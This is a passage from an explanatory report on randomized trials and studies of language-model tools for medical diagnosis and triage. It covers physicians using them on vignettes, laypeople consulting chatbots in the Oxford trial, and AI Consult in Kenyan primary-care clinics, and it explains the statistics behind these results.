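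Everett and colleagues credit the redesigned tool for the gain, because GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials. They may be right, but other things also changed. In 2024, about a third of the physicians had used a language model at most once. A year later, fewer than a tenth had never used one. A facilitator also showed the later participants how to paste the whole case into the tool, so it nearly always had the complete facts. No group used ordinary ChatGPT with the same demonstration, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the design.

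### The ALLIANCE trial

The ALLIANCE trial tested a commercial product instead of a general chatbot. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease* (2026) reports that Johannes Knitza and colleagues randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to work with or without Prof. Valmed, a language-model system with the certification the European Union requires for medical products. Only about a quarter of the physicians specialized in rheumatology, the treatment of joint and immune-system diseases. The control group could use any resource except language models, according to the trial's registry entry, Philipps University Marburg's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*.

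The three cases came from published reports and were hard. In one, participants had to diagnose a 61-year-old man from little more than ringing ears, hearing loss, joint pain, blurred vision and red eyes. He had Cogan syndrome, a rare inflammatory disease of the eyes and inner ears.

The physicians named the correct diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases with the tool and in 35.0% without it. The tool alone also scored 33.3%. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports an adjusted odds ratio of 0.99, or almost no difference. With three cases per physician, the estimate is still imprecise. A rough calculation that treats every answer as independent gives a range from a loss of 14 percentage points to a gain of 10.

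Both groups had first answered without any help, with accuracies of 22.2% and 23.3%. The physicians with Prof. Valmed improved by 11 points, and the control group improved by nearly 12 with ordinary searches. Without a control group, the 11-point gain would have looked like the benefit of the tool.

The tool did save time. Physicians took 94 seconds per case with it and 206 without it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Equal accuracy in about half the time would be useful if the saving holds up when the facts are spread over a patient's record instead of a few lines of text. More worryingly, average confidence in the group with the tool rose from 39% to 57%, while accuracy rose from 22% to 33%. These physicians became both more accurate and more overconfident, as did the control group. Knitza and colleagues also saw signs that physicians relied too much on the tool.

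### Two reasons for finding no gain

The results of the four trials are below, with Everett and colleagues' two groups on separate lines. The ALLIANCE figures are percentages of cases diagnosed correctly, and the others are percentages of available points.

| Trial | Physicians without the model | Physicians with the model | Model alone | Effect of access (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74 | 76 | 92 | 2 points (−4 to 8) |
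| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | 35.7 | 43.0 | 43.7 | 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | 75 | 85 | 87 | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| Everett and colleagues, model second | 75 | 82 | 87 | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| ALLIANCE | 35.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | Odds ratio 0.99 |

The 2024 trial and ALLIANCE both found no clear gain in accuracy, but for different reasons. In the 2024 trial, the model did much better than the physicians, but physicians who used it improved little. In ALLIANCE, physicians who copied the tool's first answer every time would have done only about as well as those with a search engine.

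After the first result, a hospital might train its doctors, change how the tool presents its advice, or have the model give an opinion on every case unprompted. These changes would do little if the tool is no more accurate than the staff, and the hospital would do better to look for a stronger one. It can tell which situation it is in only if somebody has also tested the model alone on the same cases.

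Physicians and a tool with equal average scores could still do better together if they solve different cases. If physicians solve 35 cases in 100 and the tool solves a different 33, someone who always knew which answer to trust would solve 68. But physicians rarely know that, and three cases are too few to show whether the tool was right where they were wrong. There is a hint of such a gain in ALLIANCE. The correct diagnosis was among the first three suggestions 47.6% of the time for the tool, 39.2% for the control group, and 49.2% for physicians with the tool. The difference between the two groups of physicians could easily be due to chance, but a tool that adds a good candidate to the list might still prompt the right test.

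An earlier trial by several of the same researchers shows how different the result can be when the model is much more accurate than its users. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students*, gave 68 medical students three rheumatology cases, with or without GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4. Students with the model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without it and 71.6% for the model alone. A fuller account of the trial, *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (2025), gives an adjusted odds ratio of 7.0, with an interval from 3.8 to 14.4.

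Only part of this 45-point gap is due to the model. The students in the GPT-4o group had already scored 46.1% before consulting it, well above the control group, and improved by about 31 points afterward. They also spent roughly twice as long on each case, and the cases came from an online teaching site that may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Even so, 31 points is several times larger than any gain in the trials with physicians. The students knew less than the physicians, so they had more to gain, and they may also have been more willing to give up their own answers. The task also made it easy to adopt the model's answer, since copying the name of a disease takes less effort than filling in Goh and colleagues' grid.

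### The average effect

To combine studies that use different scales, researchers convert each result to a common unit. Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ is the average score with the model and M₂ the average without it. The pooled standard deviation s measures how far individual scores typically lie from their group's average. J is a correction factor slightly below 1 that matters only in small studies; with 50 participants it is about 0.98.

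Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found an effect size (g) of 0.20 (interval 0.12 to 0.29). Their update includes research up to June 2026. According to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026), it covers 42 studies and 101 effect sizes, because many studies report several comparisons, and gives a g of 0.22 (interval 0.18 to 0.27).

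If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.22 means that the average physician with a model does better than about 59% of physicians without one. The difference in points depends on the standard deviation. Goh and colleagues planned their first trial around a standard deviation of 16 points, so a g of 0.22 would be between 3 and 4 points. If each answer is either right or wrong and half are right, the standard deviation is 50 points, and the same g is 11 points. By convention a g of 0.2 counts as small, but getting 61 diagnoses right out of 100 instead of 50 would matter a great deal to patients.

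The narrow interval describes the average over all these studies. A hospital cannot use it to predict the effect of its own tool, because the effects differ so much from one study to another. The effect is about 0.4 on this scale in the management trial and about 0 in ALLIANCE. Tretow and colleagues also report that the benefit varied substantially, and Yesil Science mentions the medical field and the particular model as sources of the variation.

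The format of a model's advice also affects how much it helps physicians. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) tested physicians on radiology cases with the model's advice in different formats. The model's standard output raised accuracy by 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8), and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0). Neither gain was clear by itself, but physicians with advice did better overall, and the format had a large effect that a buyer could not judge from knowing only which model a product uses.

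### Whether newer models help more

The pooled results hardly show the larger gains one would expect from better models. Between the two versions of the meta-analysis, the number of studies nearly tripled, but g rose only from 0.20 to 0.22. If every effect size counted equally, the added ones would average between 0.23 and 0.24. This is weak evidence either way, because a study published in 2026 may have tested a model from 2023. Three of the four trials in the table used GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

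Some studies of newer models report much larger gains. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) had 42 orthopedic physicians diagnose the same 40 cases twice, the second time with suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.8% among physicians of intermediate rank and from 58.7% to 83.3% among senior ones. No control group took a second look without the model. In ALLIANCE, a second attempt with ordinary resources raised scores by nearly 12 points, so part of the improvement may not be due to Claude. It would be surprising if Claude contributed nothing, since the gains were about 25 points, roughly twice as large, and a model's broad training should be useful for rare diseases.

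Most likely, newer models increase how much physicians could gain, but their actual gain still depends on the tool and the task. A proper test would give one group of physicians an old model, a second group a new model through the same interface, and a third group no model, with all three working on the same cases.

### Whether a vignette is just another exam

Vignettes share the licensing exam's biggest simplification, which is that someone else has already gathered the facts. Everett and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own trial. They add that language models may have an advantage on vignettes because they are trained on text that contains many of them, and that the models would lose this advantage with real patients. The time limits for the trial's cases also follow those of a standard exam.

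A vignette trial can show what physicians do with a model's advice, which an exam score cannot. The objection is correct about the cases, but both groups face the same artificial ones, so the trial can still measure this by comparing the groups. In the 2024 trial, GPT-4's 92% would have looked like another excellent exam result if physicians using it had not been tested as well.

The artificial setting can still make the model's effect look larger or smaller than it would be in a clinic. Doctors in a vignette trial get a complete case that they can paste into the model within seconds, which overstates its benefit. In a clinic they have to notice the relevant facts and type them in while the patient waits. But the control group in such a trial is also unusually strong, because its members have several quiet minutes per case to look things up. A tired doctor with a full waiting room makes slips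 that these volunteers would not, so a tool that catches slips would have more to correct in a clinic. Adjusting vignette results by a fixed amount therefore can't predict the effect in a clinic, which trials with real patients have to measure directly.

A vignette trial is more useful for ruling out a tool than for showing that it helps in practice. If a tool is no more accurate than doctors with a search engine when it has all the facts, as in ALLIANCE, it is hard to see why its diagnoses would be better when some of the facts are missing. A clear gain on vignettes shows only that doctors can benefit when conditions are good and the cases are difficult. Each of the four trials used three to six cases, and a tool that helps with a puzzling rash may add nothing, or prompt a needless test, for the sore throats and blood pressure checks that fill much of a doctor's week.

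## Testing whether untrained users can obtain the model's knowledge

The physicians in the vignette trials knew which findings mattered and could usually tell a plausible diagnosis from an absurd one. Most people who ask a chatbot about their health can do neither. The hypothetical laypeople in the first table got 32 more cases in 100 right with the model, but only because they described every case completely and usually accepted its advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested real people and found that those who used a chatbot were worse at naming the likely condition than those who didn't.

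### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right course of action, which could be self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each scenario, and their combined lists became the answer key.

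Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 British adults, chosen to resemble the national population, and asked each to imagine being the patient in up to two scenarios. They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers), or, as a control, whatever source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants then chose a course of action and named all the conditions they considered relevant. Naming one condition on the doctors' list counted as a correct answer. The researchers collected 600 answers per group between August and October 2024, and 600 more from each model working alone with the full text of the scenarios.

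| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

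On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and picked the right course of action in 56.3%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users named one, that ratio implies that about 47% of the control group did, so access to a chatbot lowered the rate by roughly 13 percentage points. The groups did not differ detectably in choosing a course of action. About 43% of all answers were right, compared with 20% for blind guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

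The users did not seem to notice that the chatbot had failed to help. People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

### From the scenario to the final answer

The models named a relevant condition less often when a person described the case, in about 69% of conversations instead of 95%. Then even more was lost between the conversation and the user's answer. If *r* is the share of users who reported a relevant condition after the model had named one, then

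0.686 × *r* ≤ 0.345, so *r* ≤ 0.50.

At best, half of the users who received a correct suggestion reported one.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Only seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour. The model suggested indigestion, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint from the *New York Times*. The participant had not said where the pain was or how often it came, details that might have pointed to gallstones.

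In another conversation, the participant played a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The participant told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down, and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o replied that this might be a migraine or a tension headache. It recommended a dark, quiet room, fluids, ordinary painkillers, and seeing a doctor if the symptoms persisted or got worse. The scenario described a subarachnoid hemorrhage, and a real patient who followed this advice could have died.

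The participant had left out that the headache came on suddenly, which is the classic sign of such a bleed. Another participant with the same scenario mentioned it, and GPT-4o's answer was to go to the emergency room. But the second message also described the worst headache ever and asked what to do, so the comparison does not prove that mentioning the sudden onset changed the advice. The first participant was also not solely to blame, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, and a doctor who heard that description would have asked how the headache began before recommending rest.

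The models made other mistakes that had little to do with missing facts. In two of the 30 conversations, a model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In two others, the model focused on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that was not central to the case. In one conversation, a model recommended part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency line to a user in Britain. Some users redirected a model after an error, as one did with Llama 3 in the kidney stone scenario.

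When a model suggested a correct condition, it usually suggested wrong ones too. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were correct, barely better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. They had little basis for choosing among the suggestions. Two users explained their choice partly by treating the model like a person, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident".

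The lenient scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. One matching condition is enough for a correct answer, so a model that lists many conditions has more chances to be right than a person who lists one or two. The scoring can't explain why the control group beat the chatbot users, because the same rule applied to both groups.

The users had to draw out the model's knowledge themselves. In the trial by Roemer and colleagues, medical students gained far more from GPT-4o, probably in large part because they had enough training to know which facts to mention and which suggestions to take seriously.

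### Exam questions and simulated users

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score on them with its users' accuracy. The MedQA score was higher than the users' accuracy at naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario. In several, the model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

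The MedQA scores also hardly correlated with the users' results, so they did not show which scenarios users would struggle with. But only six of the questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned subarachnoid hemorrhage, and scores based on so few questions are too noisy to reveal a moderate correlation. The gap between the MedQA scores and the users' lower results is much harder to dismiss. The models could already get from complete facts to an answer, and the losses came before and after that step.

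Simulated users should predict real users' results better than exam questions do, because they have to hold a conversation with the model. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it each scenario, and let it consult each of the three models. It repeated each scenario ten times per model, for 300 conversations in all.

The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than the real ones. They chose the right course of action in 57.3%, almost exactly the rate the models achieved alone. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated users chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

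To see whether the simulation at least identified the harder scenarios, the researchers fitted a line that predicts real users' accuracy from simulated users' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated users scored 10 points higher on one scenario than another, real users were predicted to do the same. A slope of 0 would mean no relation.

| Slope (± 95% margin) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
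|---|---|---|---|
| Course of action | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |
| Relevant conditions | −0.01 ± 0.34 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

With ten scenarios per model, the intervals are wide, and a weak relation is possible in most of these cases. But every interval lies well below 1.

Research outside medicine suggests why. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators gave more information up front and objected less when a conversation went wrong. Tests with such simulators would miss the omissions that Bean and colleagues found in their transcripts. Making each conversation more realistic may not solve the problem. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out that judges who rate one dialogue at a time can miss differences that appear only across many dialogues. This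 may be why clinicians found KlinikeBench's simulated patients so human-like. Each conversation can be believable even if none of the patients forgets to mention the important symptom.

Simulated users are still useful for quick, repeatable comparisons between models, as *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* argues. A developer could use them to find models that fail even with a cooperative patient, but success with such a patient is only weak evidence that a model would work for the public.

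### Participants who were not ill

Ethan Goh, who led the 2024 trial of GPT-4 with physicians, told the *New York Times* that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about a made-up scenario. Participants know only what the scenario says, so they can't answer further questions about the pain as a sick person could. They were also paid £2.25, which is a weaker reason to be thorough than fearing for your life.

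In one respect, though, participants in the Oxford trial had an easier task than patients do, because doctors had written a clear account of their symptoms for them. A patient's problem is normally put into words during history-taking. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) illustrates the value of this step with an older study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis made from the referral letter and the patient's history agreed with the one finally accepted in 66 cases. The trial's participants could skip much of this work, but they still left out important facts.

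Real conversations have similar faults. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) examined 11,000 health conversations between people and chatbots and found that some users gave incomplete context and some asked leading questions, which can prompt a model to agree with what the user already believes. Several participants in the Oxford trial also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Sick people's conversations with chatbots probably fail in the same ways as those in the trial, though the exact percentages probably differ.

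### Newer models

All three models date from 2024, and OpenAI has since retired its model. Even when given every fact, the models chose the wrong course of action almost half the time. Mahdi says in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the models were already so accurate that their medical knowledge would be hard to improve, and that the problem was the interaction with people, but this is true of naming conditions and not of choosing a course of action.

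Progress has been slow in judging what level of care a person needs. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on sorting 45 cases into emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The best model, o1-mini, got 74% right. Newer models were not more accurate overall, although those that reason before answering had become better at recognizing when people could look after themselves.

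In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 60 cases they wrote and varied in 16 ways each. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, though it recognized classic ones such as stroke (Epocrates, *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation*, 2026). People often play down their own symptoms, and when the case description did so, the odds of a less urgent recommendation rose 11.7-fold. An increase of that size would turn a 10% chance of such a recommendation into about 57%.

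Neither study involved users, and the wording of the test may have caused some of the errors. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the exam-like prompts given to ChatGPT Health do not resemble the messages patients write. This is good reason to distrust the 52% as an estimate of how often the service fails in practice. But patients' messages also tend to contain fewer facts, which current models still handle badly. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), eleven models judged urgency correctly 66.9% of the time when they had sufficient information and 33.5% when they did not.

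When a user leaves out facts, a model can ask for them. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the earlier version. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports a user study in which people using a chatbot designed to seek context supplied clarifying details much more often than people using an ordinary chatbot, who were more likely to change the subject or leave early.

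Follow-up questions mainly address what users leave out. Suppose they worked perfectly and the model named a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, but only half of those users reported it. Then about 48% of users would give a correct answer, roughly matching the control group, which used a search engine. The true figure might be higher, because a model with all the facts would probably also make fewer wrong suggestions. Still, a chatbot that asks good questions may also need to give a clearer final answer to beat a web search.

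A Chinese trial that finished in July 2025 tested somewhat newer models with real users. The registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2025), gives a target of 6,360 laypeople, each of whom answered one of 48 cases unaided and then again with either DeepSeek or a search engine. The researchers also tested models alone and 33 physicians on the same cases, which makes it possible to distinguish a weak model from one whose users fail to benefit. The exclusion rules could favor the chatbot, because the researchers excluded people who finished in under six minutes with DeepSeek but only those who finished in under three with a search engine. If hasty participants do worse, the stricter limit may have removed more of them from the DeepSeek group.

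## Measuring the effect in working clinics

A clinician with a real patient can ask questions, examine the patient and order tests, but must do so while other patients wait. Two studies in a chain of Kenyan clinics compared clinicians who had a language-model tool, AI Consult, with clinicians who did not. In both, physicians who read the records judged that clinicians with the tool had made better decisions, but neither study showed that these clinicians' patients did better.

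The chain, Penda Health, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers study for three years and complete a supervised internship, after which they can diagnose and prescribe independently.

### How AI Consult checks a visit

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, which runs inside the software clinical officers use to write their notes. When an officer moves from one part of the record, such as the clinical notes or the diagnosis, to the next, the software sends everything entered so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It adds instructions that describe Penda's clinics, summarize treatment guidelines and give examples of serious and minor problems. GPT-4o returns a color, a reason and a suggested action, on average in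 under three seconds. Green means no concern. Yellow makes a bell ring on the screen, which the officer may ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but they can still leave the record unchanged.

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, described one such alert in the NPR story *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Michigan Public, 2026). She had attributed a four-month-old boy's fever and stuffy nose to a cold when she got a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard a whooshing sound, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. GPT-4o could raise the alert only because the heart rate was in the record, and Njeri still had to listen to the boy's heart with a stethoscope to find the defect.

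The timing of the advice mattered a lot. Penda considered running the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. For the same reason, Penda preferred a fast model to slower ones that reason at length, even though those can do better on difficult health questions.

An earlier version worked only when the officer pressed a button. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that officers' use of it rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024, while Penda trained and encouraged its staff. Some officers pressed the button only for cases they found difficult, which left out cases where they were confident but wrong. The automatic version was meant to catch those cases.

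### The 2025 rollout

When Penda introduced the automatic version in January 2025, it gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, chosen effectively at random. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 of those visits. The reductions that OpenAI announced, 16% in diagnostic errors and 13% in treatment errors, come from these ratings.

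These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Together, the relative and absolute figures imply that the physicians found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

The physicians rating the records often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement cannot explain why one group did better, and it usually makes a real difference look smaller. A more serious concern is that the physicians saw only the records, so they could easily mistake a failure to write something down for a failure to ask about it. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and their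 largest improvement was a 32% reduction in history-taking errors. Some of the apparent improvement in care may therefore be better record-keeping.

Simply installing the tool achieved much less. Penda also ran GPT-4o on the control group's records without showing clinicians the alerts, so Korom and colleagues could compare how often each group finished a visit with a red alert unresolved. At first both groups did so in 35% to 40% of visits, which means clinicians who could see the alerts were doing little about them. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached individual clinicians, and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

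The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month (95% confidence interval −3.0 to 11.1) and 12.7% afterward (6.8 to 18.3). The coaching may not account for all of the improvement, because clinicians also had more practice by then and Penda had made the software faster. But a hospital that buys similar software and does nothing else should not count on a 13% reduction. It should also expect longer visits, since the median was 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without.

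The rollout showed little about patients' health. Penda's follow-up calls reached only about 38% of patients, and the difference in how many still felt unwell was small enough to be due to chance. Korom and colleagues also found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere after receiving an inappropriate medicine (7.9%) than after receiving only appropriate ones (12.3%). Perhaps patients who don't get the antibiotic they expected look for it elsewhere. If so, counting visits to other clinics as a bad outcome could make a tool look worse for improving prescriptions.

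### The 2026 trial

OpenAI funded the 2025 study and took part in its analysis. The Gates Foundation funded the next study, a cluster-randomized trial. OpenAI had helped Penda develop AI Consult but had no role in the research. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025.

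Research assistants telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days and lost contact with only 90 of them. Neither the assistants nor the patients knew which officers had the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Kenyan family physicians, who also did not know which group patients were in, decided which reported events counted.

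| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the record | Rated on a five-point scale | | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the record | Rated on a five-point scale | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Correct antibiotic decision for fever | 46% | 42% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 5.5% | 4.7% | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
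| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospitalization or death | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

The first two rows come from the physicians' ratings of 2,000 records. If 70% of the control group's diagnoses earned at least "agree" for appropriateness, an odds ratio of 1.74 would mean that about 80% earned it with the tool. These are clear gains in the same direction as the 2025 results.

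The software also let officers copy the model's suggestions into the record, so an officer could earn a higher rating by accepting a better-worded plan, even if the patient received much the same care. Specific actions are harder to improve through better wording alone, and the trial found no clear gain in those it examined. The antibiotic comparison involved only 315 patients with fever, too few to reveal a moderate change. The blood pressure comparison involved more than 5,500 adults, and the tool group diagnosed slightly fewer new cases, a difference that could be due to chance.

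Patients in the two groups were equally satisfied, and the median visit took 11 minutes in both. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, more than the 4 cents GPT-4o cost. Agweyu and colleagues had not planned the spending comparison, so it needs confirmation.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports treatment failure rates of 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. NPR reports the same result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which was not statistically significant. There were 102 failures among 4,693 patients in the tool group and 94 among 4,654 in the other group, a raw odds ratio of 1.08. The 23% decrease comes from the odds ratio of 0.77 that Agweyu and colleagues found after adjusting for differences between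 clinics and between officers.

A likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups worked in different clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 of the patients saw an officer without the tool and 90 saw one with it. At Kawangware, the numbers were 24 and 329. If patients at some clinics are sicker, or more likely to come back, the group that treats more of them will have more failures whether or not the tool helps. Two invented clinics show how this can happen:

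| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics together | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 92 of 4,000 (2.3%) |

The tool lowers the failure rate by a fifth in each clinic. But most of the tool group's patients are at clinic B, where failures are common, so the group's overall failure rate is higher than that of the group without the tool. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

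Agweyu and colleagues do not report failure rates for each clinic, so this explanation is an inference. Differences between officers could have had a similar effect. If a few officers in the tool group had unusually many failures, for instance, the statistical model would attribute part of the excess to those officers rather than to the tool.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it mostly compares officers who worked in the same places. But the estimate changes direction with the adjustment, so it depends heavily on the statistical model, and about 200 failures spread over 16 clinics and 103 officers are little data for fitting that model. Agweyu and colleagues add that the estimates favored the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. Those estimates are not independent, because the method pulls each one toward the average of all the clinics, so their agreement is weaker support than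 it seems.

More balanced groups at the start would have avoided much of the problem. In the 2025 rollout, Penda divided the clinicians within each clinic, which kept the groups more even. A hospital that randomizes its own staff should do the same within each ward or site.

### What officers did with the red alerts

The physicians on the panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They considered the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases, mostly so in 424, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

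The panel then judged whether the officer had been right to follow or not follow the advice, and said no in 716 cases. A reader could easily take this to mean that officers often accepted bad advice. The trial's flow diagram, whose counts match the published totals in only one arrangement, shows the opposite:

| What the officer did | Panel agreed | Panel disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 180 | 15 |
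| Followed it partly | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 18 | 214 |

In 701 of the 716 cases, the officer followed the advice only partly or not at all. The panel agreed with 92% of decisions to follow the advice fully and 8% of decisions to ignore it.

The panel may have been too hard on the officers, since it knew only what was in the record. An officer might have known that a drug was out of stock or that the patient would refuse a test. One clinician in the 2025 study complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Officers who followed only part of the advice may also have dealt with the most urgent point. But good reasons like these probably don't explain most of the 701 cases, and if they don't, a more accurate model alone would have changed little in these visits.

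*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) had examined the same question for the version with a button. In 62% of the 1,469 visits reviewed, the officer asked for advice and then changed nothing in the record. The paper also reports that officers acted on 58% of harmful advice but only 22% of beneficial advice. Comparing these rates gives the misleading impression that officers tended to pick the wrong suggestions. When the researchers rechecked the advice rated most dangerous, they found that most of it involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer "follows" such advice by doing nothing, while beneficial advice usually requires a change.

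### How many patients a trial needs

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Few medical interventions halve the rate of a bad outcome, and a tool that gives advice to clinicians who already treat 98% of patients without a failure was never likely to. A fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would still be a quarter fewer failures. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

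n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the tool has no effect, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With 2.0% and 1.5%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.000025 ≈ 10,800.

The trial analyzed about 4,700 patients per group. The shortage is larger than the formula indicates, because it does not account for clustering, the resemblance between patients of the same officer. In their plan, the researchers assumed that clustering would raise the number needed by half, which here means about 16,200 per group. With the same adjustment, the trial had only about one chance in three of detecting a fall to 1.5%.

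Halving the difference between the two rates roughly quadruples the number of patients needed to detect it, because the difference is squared in the denominator of the sample-size formula. This is why the 2025 study could establish a reduction in errors with 5,666 rated records, while the trial could not establish a reduction in failures even though it assessed far more patients.

| Change to detect | Patients per group, before allowing for clustering |
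|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors from 35% to 29% | 940 |
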